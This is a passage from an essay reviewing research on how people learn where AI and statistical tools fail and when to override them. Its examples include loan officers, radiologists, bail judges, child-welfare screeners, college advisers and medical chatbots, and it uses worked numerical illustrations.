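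Limit testing could also make users too suspicious, a risk that Karlan and Allen don't discuss. Someone who looks for failures will probably find some, and may then overestimate how common they are. Even ordinary errors made Dietvorst's participants reluctant to use a good statistical model. Users who test a system's limits therefore need to know how often the failures they find would occur in their daily work.

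### Which patterns of error people can learn

Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an error boundary from experience. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. They gained 4 cents by accepting a right answer and lost 16 by accepting a wrong one, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. The researchers made up the rule for defects at random, so players could not judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed.

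In the simplest version, Marvin failed on every object of one kind, such as small circles, and on nothing else. Players improved with practice, but they did not always learn the rule directly. One player stopped accepting Marvin's answers on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override those too, but made another mistake on a small red one before she consistently overrode Marvin on all small circles.

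Players scored lower when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles. They also tended to score lower when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible patterns to consider. Randomness in Marvin's failures also made learning harder. When Marvin failed on 85 or 70 per cent of one kind of object and never on others, players still improved over time. But when it failed on 85 per cent of one kind and 15 per cent of everything else, the share of players choosing the best action stayed close to half.

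The payments may explain part of that last result. Accepting an answer about the safer objects earned 4 cents when Marvin never failed on them, but only 1 cent on average when it failed on 15 per cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). A player who had noticed the pattern might still have pressed "compute" every time because there was so little to gain from accepting. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers in each condition to exclude careless ones, which may make the learning they did find look stronger than it was.

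The radiologist's system has the kind of boundary that players found hardest, since it errs on 5 per cent of newer scans as well as 55 per cent of old ones. She has an advantage over the players because she can read the scans herself. But she doesn't find out straight away whether the system was right, and nobody has told her to watch the machine's age.

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) suggests that people can miss even a simple pattern in an AI's errors when the material is realistic. Participants watched videos of blood vessels and decided, with help from an AI assistant, whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. Afterwards, 72 per cent said they did not know, or were unsure whether they knew, what types of error the assistant made. The researchers had tuned some assistants to do better on one type of vessel than on the other. Of the 33 people who answered a question about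 these assistants' errors, 21 thought the errors were equally common on both types.

People who understand a system's failures can sometimes prevent them. In a strategy game used in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers made an AI stop fighting under specific conditions, such as having an odd number of marines while an enemy was in the bottom left of the map. Players who understood this could use their own units to lure the enemy elsewhere, then let the AI fight. Similarly, a loan officer might correct a misleading income figure before running the system instead of overriding its answer afterwards.

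Both papers conclude that a system with simple, predictable failures may serve users better than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. Bansal and colleagues add that developers should compare the accuracy they would give up with the errors users could then catch.

### Learning the limits of a real system

Marvin's errors were artificial, but people have also tried to learn the limits of a real translation system. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people recordings of French passages with English translations by Whisper, a speech system. Participants could send any sentence for professional retranslation before a separate AI answered a question using the English text. They earned 12 points for a correct answer, minus a share of those points for each sentence they sent, and lost 6 points if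 they missed an error that made the answer wrong.

People with intermediate or fluent French became better at sending only the sentences that needed it. People with basic French did not improve, and tended to send more sentences to avoid the penalty. Participants responded most to surface errors, such as incomplete sentences. They found it hardest to detect errors related to a passage's topic, although the system translated sport worse than science.

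The experiment was small, with only 16 passages and 13 to 18 people at each level of French. Eleven of the passages contained an error that would lead to a wrong answer, so participants had far more errors to learn from than most users would. Their reliance on surface signs is still concerning, because these signs don't help people spot a false sentence that is fluent and complete.

### When outcomes teach little

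Risk scores are harder to learn about than translations because they are probabilities. In March 2019, Green and Chen had 1,156 people predict whether defendants would be rearrested or miss their trial, and 732 predict whether borrowers would default (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). Each person estimated the risk in 40 real cases. One group worked alone, and five others saw estimates from a statistical tool that Green and Chen had built to resemble those in use. Of these five, one had to make its own prediction before seeing the tool's, another saw which facts had raised or lowered the estimate, and another learned the true outcome after each case.

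People who saw the tool's estimate were generally more accurate than those who worked alone, except for the group that was told the outcomes. But in every condition, participants could not judge well how accurate they or the tool had been, and did not adjust how much they relied on the tool to how well it performed. They also responded to the tool in a racially biased way.

Forty outcomes contain little information about a risk tool, so the failure of feedback need not be a failure to learn. Suppose a tool gives each of 40 defendants a risk of 30 per cent. If every estimate is exactly right, about 12 will be rearrested or miss their trial, but chance alone could easily make it 7 or 17. A statistician who saw 17 could not be sure that the tool's estimates were too low. Marvin's players learned faster because they could see immediately that an answer was wrong.

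Green and Chen tested members of the public, not judges or loan officers, so professionals might do better. But professionals get poorer feedback than these participants did. A loan officer waits months or years to see whether a borrower repays, and a court that detains a defendant can't see what he would have done if released. Users of risk scores will therefore often have to learn about a tool's weaknesses from someone who has analysed thousands of cases.

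### When explanations help

An explanation seems to be a quicker way to find errors. Karlan and Allen argue that explainable AI, the field that tries to make systems less opaque, is valuable partly because it helps users become practically wise. If an officer could see that the system had rejected an applicant merely because she belonged to a minority group, he would know to disregard its answer. They think new information is almost always good for a suitably wise and well-trained user if it comes in a usable form. A live display of every number in a network would not help even a computer scientist, so they want explanations that a reasonably intelligent non-expert can use.

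The evidence on explanations is less encouraging. In Schemmer's experiment, people who saw highlighted words switched to the advice more often when it was right, but also slightly more often when it was wrong. In Green and Chen's study, people could not judge the tool's accuracy, even when they were given explanations.

An explanation can make people more likely to accept wrong advice because it offers reasons whether the advice is right or wrong. It helps a user tell right advice from wrong only if it tends to look worse when the advice is wrong. The next table uses invented figures to show how much this matters for an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time.

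| Explanation | Looks doubtful when the advice is right | Looks doubtful when the advice is wrong | Chance of an error if it looks doubtful | Chance of an error if it looks fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to errors | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Nearly always persuasive | 5% | 10% | 33% | 19% |
| Exposes most errors | 10% | 60% | 60% | 10% |

If the explanation is nearly always persuasive, a user who finds it convincing learns almost nothing about whether the advice is right. The chance of an error falls only from 20 to 19 per cent, but she may feel much more confident in the advice.

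Explanations are more likely to expose errors when users can check them against something they know. Some of Han's participants saw a transcript of the French words the system had recognised. If it had misheard a name, someone who knew French could compare the transcript with the recording. Han and colleagues found that transcripts helped people most in learning where the system failed. Other participants saw suspected errors highlighted in the English. This made their answers more accurate, but they came to depend on the highlighting and learned less about the system. The highlighting would probably be less accurate for ordinary users, because the software that produced it had access to a correct English version. Each condition had 15 people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

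Understanding how a system works can make people less careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Researchers had told some of them what the assistant did and others how it worked. Those who learned how it worked understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The explanation may have made the assistant seem competent without helping them see which suggestions to check.

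Bansal and colleagues make the related criticism that an explanation may describe how a system works but not when it will fail. Studying the explanation may also take as long as doing the task unaided. A more direct remedy is to tell users where the system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving them "behavior descriptions", which state how well a system performs on particular groups of cases. The radiologist would need only a one-sentence description covering the old machine.

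In Karlan and Allen's example of the minority applicant, the explanation meets the conditions for being useful because it exposes a reason that the officer can recognise as illegitimate. He would find it harder to recognise discrimination through postcodes, because the explanation might list only a postcode, and he would have to know who lived there to see the problem.

### The algorithm's own confidence

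Many systems report a confidence figure with each answer. If the figure is high when the system is right and low when the system is wrong, a user can decide which answers to follow without learning the error boundary. The AUC can measure how well the figure separates right answers from wrong ones, just as it can measure how well a person does.

In a paper also called *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much this helps. They showed 110 people in the United States three-second animations of falling coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered, rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their own. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five AI assistants.

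| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Among the assistants that were 66 per cent accurate, a higher AUC led to significantly better final answers. The assistant that was 55 per cent accurate helped people as much as the best of these, and significantly more than the other three.

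To see how a less accurate adviser can help so much, consider one whose confidence is always high when it is right and low when it is wrong. A user should follow it whenever its confidence is high and use her own answer otherwise. If her accuracy is the same on both groups of cases, the most she can expect is:

final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Suppose an adviser is right 55 per cent of the time, a user is right 57 per cent of the time, and she knows when the adviser is right. Out of 100 cases, she follows the adviser on the 55 it gets right and answers the other 45 herself, getting about 26 of those right, for a total of about 81. Now suppose another adviser is right 66 per cent of the time, but she can't use its confidence to tell when it is right, and she can't tell which of her own answers are better. Her best option is to follow it every time, which gives her 66 right answers.

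By the same formula, an adviser that was right only a quarter of the time could match the uninformative 66 per cent adviser, as long as it always signalled its errors. The user would know to ignore it whenever it was wrong, so its mistakes would not harm her decisions.

Accuracy still matters when two advisers both signal their errors perfectly. By the formula, the same user would reach 85 per cent with the 66 per cent adviser and 81 per cent with the 55 per cent one. The tie at 78 in the experiment probably reflects differences between the participants. The people assigned to the less accurate assistant were four points better before they received any advice, and each group had only 21 to 23 members.

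The benefit of knowing when an algorithm's advice is uncertain also depends on whether the user can do something useful in response. A person who can only guess gains little from the warning unless she can ask a colleague or order another test. The warning is less useful if the cases that are hard for the algorithm are hard for her too.

Another limitation is that participants had 100 chances to learn what the assistant's confidence meant, and saw the correct answer after each one. New users have no such experience. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that people often trust an AI more when it gives high confidence ratings, even if it is inaccurate. Showing high confidence can therefore do harm if it doesn't indicate how likely the AI is to be right.

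A buyer may rarely have to choose between accuracy and informative confidence. Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of open language models on a reading test and found that the more accurate models usually had more informative confidence too, with a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC. There were exceptions, which a buyer could not have identified from overall accuracy alone. Developers can often correct a generally overconfident system by rescaling its confidence figures, but rescaling does not improve its AUC. Improving AUC usually requires changing the model or its training.

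### What language models convey about their confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and researchers can use these to estimate how confident it is in an answer. The user usually sees only the prose. If the model writes with the same assurance when its probability is 55 per cent as when it is 95, she misses a signal that could have helped her and may overestimate how reliable its answer is. Li and Steyvers cite 2025 work by Steyvers and other colleagues, which found that people were better at picking out the answers likely to be right when a model's explanations communicated its confidence effectively.

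Better wording of a model's confidence helps only if that confidence tracks its accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training questions.

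This looks like a large gain in self-knowledge, but Yax and colleagues found that the models had learned two different things. On questions similar to the training questions, their confidence followed their accuracy. On less similar questions, it mostly followed consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one answer over the others:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ greatest possible entropy)

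Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. A model that assigns 25 per cent to each of four options has a consistency of 0. If it instead assigns 97 per cent to a wrong option and 1 per cent to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88, although its chance of answering correctly is only 1 per cent.

A model's consistency is a fair guide to its accuracy in subjects it has learned well, because the answer it gives most often is then usually right. Consistency is a poor guide where the model has firmly learned something false. One trained model strongly overestimated its accuracy on many medical questions that it almost always got wrong. The researchers suggest that a model may learn false information as firmly as true information, which would make such errors impossible to detect from the model alone.

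A user can test a chatbot's consistency by asking it the same question several times. If the answers vary, she has reason to doubt them. Answers that agree may still all contain the same mistake, so she needs an independent source to check them.

These models were much smaller than leading commercial ones, and they answered without working through the problem first. Larger models that reason at length might detect more of their own errors. The researchers also read the trained confidence directly from the network, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could convey it to a user in words.

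### Rarer errors and frequent updates

As a system improves, its users see fewer errors that could teach them its limits. Suppose a loan officer needs to see ten errors to recognise a pattern, and he reads 20 recommendations a day. If one in five is wrong, he will meet ten errors in two and a half days. If one in fifty is wrong, it will take him 25 working days. If the errors are also so plausible that he notices only half of them, it will take 50 working days, or ten weeks. If the supplier updates the system every three months, a new version may arrive soon after he has learned the old one's weaknesses.

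An update can make a person's knowledge of where an algorithm fails harmful. Suppose a system is right about all 80 scans from newer machines but only 10 of the 20 from an old one. A radiologist has learned to read the old machine's scans herself and follow the system on the rest. She gets 16 of the old machine's scans right, so her total is 96. An update then raises the system's own score from 90 to 93, with 18 right on the old machine's scans and 75 on the newer ones. If she still reads the old machine's scans herself, her total falls to 91 (75 + 16). Even if she learns to follow the new system every time, she scores only 93, because its remaining errors are no longer mainly on scans she reads better than it does.

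Bansal and colleagues report this effect in related experiments, where updates made an AI more accurate but hurt the joint performance of people and AI. They recommend backward-compatible updates, in which the new version stays right on the cases the old one got right. The update in the example is not backward compatible, because it gets wrong five of the newer scans that the old version got right.

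Researchers have hardly studied how people cope with a series of such changes in current AI systems. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies, says that researchers have not revisited the concept of a mental model in light of modern AI systems. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI errors. Han's participants did learn something about a current kind of system, but the system stayed the same throughout their 16 passages.

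Users can at least keep the hard cases from earlier tests and rerun them after every update. The radiologist would then see that the system now reads the old machine's scans well, and she could drop her rule. She would miss the five new errors, because she had no reason to include newer scans among her hard cases. To find such errors, she would also need to test a random sample of ordinary scans, large enough to reveal a failure rate of 6 per cent.

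## Breadth of knowledge and what it adds to the decision

A user who knows where a system fails can tell which recommendations to doubt, but to reach a better decision she usually needs some knowledge that the system lacks. Karlan and Allen count breadth of knowledge as a component of practical wisdom, though they distinguish only between breadth across several subjects and breadth within one. For a user considering a recommendation, it is more useful to ask what the knowledge is about, because that determines what she should do with it.

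### Four kinds of knowledge

In the bakery example, the risk of default is 18 per cent and the bank's limit is 10 per cent. Each row of this table describes something that could justify approving the loan. The details are invented.

| Knowledge of | What the officer knows | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Bakeries that start supplying supermarkets wait months for payment, so their income often dips for a year and then recovers | The fall in income is a weaker sign of trouble than the score implies |
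| The particular case | A flood closed this bakery for two months | The applicant belongs to a safer group than the system could see |
| How the data and score were produced | The income figure comes from a nine-month tax return that the software read as a full year | The score rests on a wrong input, so he should correct it and run the system again |
| What the decision does to people | Repayments would begin before the new oven is working, when the owner has least cash | A later start would lower the risk itself |

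The error in the tax return is the easiest to act on, since the officer can prove it and the system can recalculate the score. His knowledge of supermarkets is the weakest reason for an override. If the bank's records include enough bakeries with supermarket contracts, the system may already have learned that their income recovers, and his override would count that recovery twice.

He can change the repayment date without disputing the 18 per cent, which may be an accurate estimate of the risk under the bank's usual terms.

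The flood matters because the 18 per cent is an average over businesses that the system can't tell apart. Suppose a quarter of the applicants with this score have had a temporary setback and default 6 per cent of the time, while the others default 22 per cent (0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 22 = 18). Once the officer has confirmed the flood, 6 per cent is the better estimate, and he should approve the loan. If he investigates another file with the same score and rules out a temporary cause, his estimate should rise to 22 per cent. Private information should therefore make him stricter with some applicants as well as more lenient with others.

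### Too many broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact that should override a formula's prediction. A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then a doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would still rely on the prediction, although the formula may be excellent for professors in general.

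The example is convincing because a broken leg is rare enough for the formula to omit, easy to verify, and almost certain to keep the man at home. The bakery's flood is also rare and easy to verify, but its effect is less certain, since some flooded businesses never win back their customers. A feeling that the owner is determined to succeed is neither rare nor easy to verify, and its effect is uncertain.

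Meehl did not intend the example as general permission to override a formula. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their overrides are wrong more often than right.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how easily this happens. Suppose that 20 cases in 1,000 contain a broken leg, which makes the formula wrong, and that the formula is right in about 90 per cent of the other 980. If the user always follows it, she is right 882 times. Now suppose she spots 16 of the 20 broken legs but also mistakes 98 of the ordinary cases for broken legs. She corrects the formula in the 16 cases and, by luck, in about 10 of the 98. In the other 88 she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. She ends with 820 right answers, 62 fewer than if she had never looked for exceptions.

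She noticed four out of five of the real exceptions, but she also mistook a tenth of the ordinary cases for exceptions. She would benefit from overriding only if she kept that share below about 2 per cent.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

People at work do sometimes override algorithmic advice in the right cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the staff of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the staff saw a risk score between 1 and 20 that a statistical tool calculated from administrative records. For the highest-risk families, they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

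The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the score on the screen sometimes differed from the one the model should have produced. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done.

Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, and about 30 per cent of the rest. When social workers visited, they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families. The staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the families the screen marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake.

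A screener could get these cases right without suspecting an error in the score. She had heard the call, and she could open the family's records, which still contained the history the tool had failed to count. If the call and records suggested danger, she had reason to investigate regardless of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to this information was a key factor. They add that the staff had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well.

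The main comparison in this study is with the corrected score, so it shows that the screeners could partly make up for a broken tool, not that they could improve on a working one. They also made better use of the tool than people with a strong aversion to algorithms would have. They investigated around 45 per cent of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but afterwards they chose more high-risk families and fewer low-risk ones.

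### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines overrides of a working tool by 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the law there allows them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores both risks and recommends release or detention.

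A judge may override the algorithm simply because she tolerates more or less risk. To separate this from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate in that group with the expected rate among the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done, but the court assigns judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate it from the records of more lenient judges.

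The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. They also estimate that 69 per cent of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same share of defendants at random, though with a standard error of 14 points. Misconduct was 15.9 per cent among the defendants the judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. The people the judges detained were therefore, on the whole, slightly safer than those they released.

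The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second, with a correlation of 0.64, so this was not just luck. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, did so at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it uses. They had no more years of experience, but they were less likely to be former police officers.

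The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts outside the algorithm. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicts risk well. They were more willing to release defendants with aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which do predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on race.

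The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. In the four shifts after they heard a case in which a person on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. In the full sample, the drop in releases brought no detectable drop in misconduct. The weaker judges would have made better decisions if they had ignored what they learned from the earlier case.

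Angelova and colleagues call the evidence on these differences suggestive, and the way they classified judges is another reason for caution. To compare behaviour, they counted a judge as highly skilled unless there was at least a 90 per cent probability that she did worse than the algorithm. Some of the "highly skilled" judges may therefore be no better than the algorithm.

The other reason is that the better judges may have succeeded partly by knowing what would help a defendant, as the loan officer does when he moves the repayment date, rather than by predicting misconduct more accurately. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely than the other judges to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. The researchers' model treats each defendant as someone who either would or would not misbehave if released, but treatment and supervision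 might change what he does.

### College advisers

College advising consists mostly of such attempts to change the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) analysed records from an advising programme at Georgia State University to find out whether advisers used information that an algorithm would not have. The advisers could see an algorithm's estimate of each student's academic risk.

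They define an expertly targeted action by three conditions: it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chooses it because of information about the student's circumstances that the algorithm lacks, and it helps this student more than it would help one without those circumstances. They also prove that nobody can establish all three from records of actions and outcomes alone, because the same records could arise if the action helped everybody equally or if the students who received it were already different.

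So they tested for something weaker. They paired students who looked alike in the university's data, then repeatedly swapped the advisers' actions between the members of each pair. If the real actions match the students' later results more closely than the swapped ones do, the actions are related to those results in a way that the data can't explain. Five of the 20 kinds of action passed this test, and they made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions. The researchers therefore estimate that two-thirds of the actions were plausibly targeted with expertise.

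This estimate is too high. It counts every instance of an action if that kind of action passed the test, including schedule recommendations, which advisers gave to most students by default. The data used for pairing also came only from enrolment, so an adviser who reacted to last term's bad grades could pass, even though any algorithm could use those grades too. Because the researchers had no record of the algorithm's risk estimates, they also couldn't tell whether an adviser was departing from them.

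The advisers' notes are better evidence. One student felt uncomfortable in a maths course and wanted to take it in the summer instead. The adviser agreed, since the student had already taken two summer classes. Another student wanted a break from maths, but the adviser pressed them to enrol because they needed the credits to stay on track. In both cases the adviser combined what the student said with knowledge of how courses fit together. Another adviser looked for classrooms close together for a student whose health made walking difficult.

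Three of the five kinds of action were associated with worse results, such as low grades. The notes suggest that advisers chose these actions for students already in trouble. When advisers told a student to book an appointment, the reason they gave most often was low engagement, such as missed appointments. But some students had asked for the help they received. A student who wants to plan next term's schedule probably already intends to come back, so the advice may not be why they return.

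A randomised trial found that the programme raised the six-year graduation rate at Georgia State by 7 percentage points but had no significant benefit at the other institutions. Georgia State's advisers in the programme had about 150 students each, compared with 300 in its ordinary advising, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from their judgement and how much from having more time to use it.

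### Giving advice the same weight every time

The bail judges often let the wrong facts count, but people can also give the right fact too little influence. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call naive advice weighting, in which a person averages her own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not she knows something valuable that the algorithm doesn't. According to Schechtman and colleagues' summary, people then rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable.

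Suppose the owner of the bakery uses an algorithm to forecast how many loaves she will sell. Her own forecasts are always 20 loaves too high. One day, however, she knows a street festival will bring in 100 extra customers, who will each buy a loaf.

| Method | Ordinary day | Festival day |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 100 | 100 |
| Owner alone | 120 | 220 |
| Halfway between the two, every day | 110 | 160 |
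| Algorithm on ordinary days, owner on the festival day | 100 | 220 |
| Algorithm, plus 100 for the festival | 100 | 200 |
| Loaves actually sold | 100 | 200 |

If she averages her forecast with the algorithm's every day, she bakes 10 loaves too many on ordinary days and is 40 short on the festival day. No other constant weight would solve the problem, because moving towards her own forecast reduces the error on the festival day but increases it on every other day. She does better if she varies the weight, ignoring the algorithm only when she knows something important.

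The last method is better still because she starts from the algorithm's number and adjusts it only for the festival, so her general tendency to overestimate doesn't affect the forecast. But she has to know how many customers a festival brings, and a wild guess could make her forecast worse than the average.

She also has to know that the algorithm has not already allowed for the festival. Radiologists seem to neglect this kind of overlap. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. Such overlap is central to the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), in which the effect of AI assistance depends partly on how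 much the AI adds to what the person already knows.

The loan officer can make the same mistake. Say that one applicant in ten defaults, odds of 1 to 9, and that a sharp fall in income doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18 per cent. The system's score already reflects the fall. If the officer then notices the fall in the file and doubles the odds again, he gets 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. He has counted the fall twice, though he feels that he and the system have independently found different reasons for concern.

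### Knowing what to tell a chatbot

A chatbot can use a person's private information from the start, but only if she recognises which facts matter.

Bean and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some could consult one of three language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever source they would normally use at home.

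| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group. The models had the medical knowledge, at least for naming conditions, but users got little of its benefit through conversation.

Part of the loss came from what users left out. One person whose scenario described gallstones told the model about severe stomach pains after a takeaway, but didn't say exactly where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the user accepted it. The scenario gave the location, but the user presumably didn't know that it helps distinguish gallstones from indigestion. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user didn't include it in the final answer. Choosing among several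 plausible suggestions also takes some medical knowledge.

These losses multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, a user supplies the decisive facts 70 per cent of the time, the model's suggestions then include the right condition 95 per cent of the time, and the user picks it out half the time. She succeeds in 33 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5). A perfect model would raise this only to 35 per cent, but always picking out the right suggestion would raise it to about 67 per cent.

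Real patients might be better than these participants at reporting pain, because they can feel where it hurts, but they might more often leave out things they don't connect with the illness, such as a new medicine. Current models may ask for missing details more often than those of 2024 did. That would help users who don't know which facts to supply, though they would still have to decide which answer to accept.

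### Breadth, depth and confidence

The gallstones case required only a little medical knowledge, and the street festival required only knowledge of the neighbourhood. It is less clear whether people who make decisions for a living need to know about more subjects or know more about one.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over nearly two decades from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain events by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many perspectives. The foxes' forecasts were more accurate. Specialists did hardly better than well-informed people from other fields, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts within their own specialty. Tetlock suspected that expertise gave hedgehogs more material for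 defending their big idea.

This is weaker evidence for breadth of knowledge than it seems. Tetlock used a questionnaire about how people thought to identify the foxes, and did not test how much they knew about different subjects. A hedgehog can be widely read and still fit everything into one theory. The foxes may have done better because they doubted themselves more readily, which is closer to metacognition than to breadth of knowledge. Even the foxes did worse than formal statistical models, so a fox with a good algorithm might often do best by following it.

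Tetlock's later work with forecasting tournaments is closer to the bail study. Angelova and colleagues compare their better judges to the best forecasters in one such tournament, who separated signal from noise better than typical forecasters. On this view, broad knowledge helps only people who can tell which parts of it are relevant to the case.

Specialists don't always have that ability. One study that Angelova and colleagues review looked at guidelines for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines. But another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other people, possibly because they know more.

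Whether depth or breadth of knowledge helps more probably depends on why the system is wrong. When a radiologist and a classifier assess the same faint shadow, she can correct the classifier only if she reads shadows well, and knowing about other subjects won't help. But more expertise in credit analysis would not have helped the loan officer discover the flood or the misread tax return. He needed to know that such things happen and that the system would miss them.

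More knowledge can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including some experienced clinical psychologists, a patient's life story in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent, while their accuracy went from 26 to 28 per cent. Guessing would have produced 20 per cent.

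This overconfidence could lead people to reject better advice from an algorithm. Suppose Oskamp's readers had also had an algorithm that was right 40 per cent of the time, and had followed it whenever their confidence was below 40 per cent. After the first instalment they would have taken its advice and scored 40 per cent. After the last, the extra reading would have made them confident enough to use their own answers instead, and they would have scored 28 per cent.

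Neither Tetlock nor Oskamp gave people an algorithm's recommendation, so we don't know whether foxes override an algorithm better than hedgehogs, or whether extra reading leads people to override it too often. Angelova and colleagues recorded which facts the judges weighed, but not how much they knew. The better judges may have had broader knowledge, or may have known the same things as their colleagues and ignored more of them.

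## Training self-knowledge and breadth

People learn good judgement from experience only under certain conditions, two of which Kahneman and Klein named in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The situation must contain valid cues, or signs reliably connected with what is happening or about to happen. People also need enough practice to learn these cues, with quick and clear feedback. Their agreement carries some weight because Kahneman had mostly studied errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions without comparing options.

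Fire commanders often meet both conditions. A burning building usually shows signs before it collapses, and the commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Stock pickers don't meet the first, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

### Why lending teaches so little

Kahneman and Klein think algorithms should replace loan officers in approving personal loans, because few borrowers default and those who will are hard to identify. The bakery's application is for a business loan, and the officer knows about the flood, but he still learns little from experience because he sees outcomes only for the loans he approves.

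| System recommends | Officer decides | Does the bank find out if this borrower would repay? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Approve | Reject | No |
| Reject | Approve | Yes |
| Reject | Reject | No |

A loan officer who overrides the system only to reject applicants never learns whether those overrides were right. If he overrides it to approve applicants, he hears about every default, but only months or years later. Luck also affects who defaults, and Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

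People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for such situations, along with the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, a loan officer who distrusts a borrower could charge her so much interest that she can't repay.

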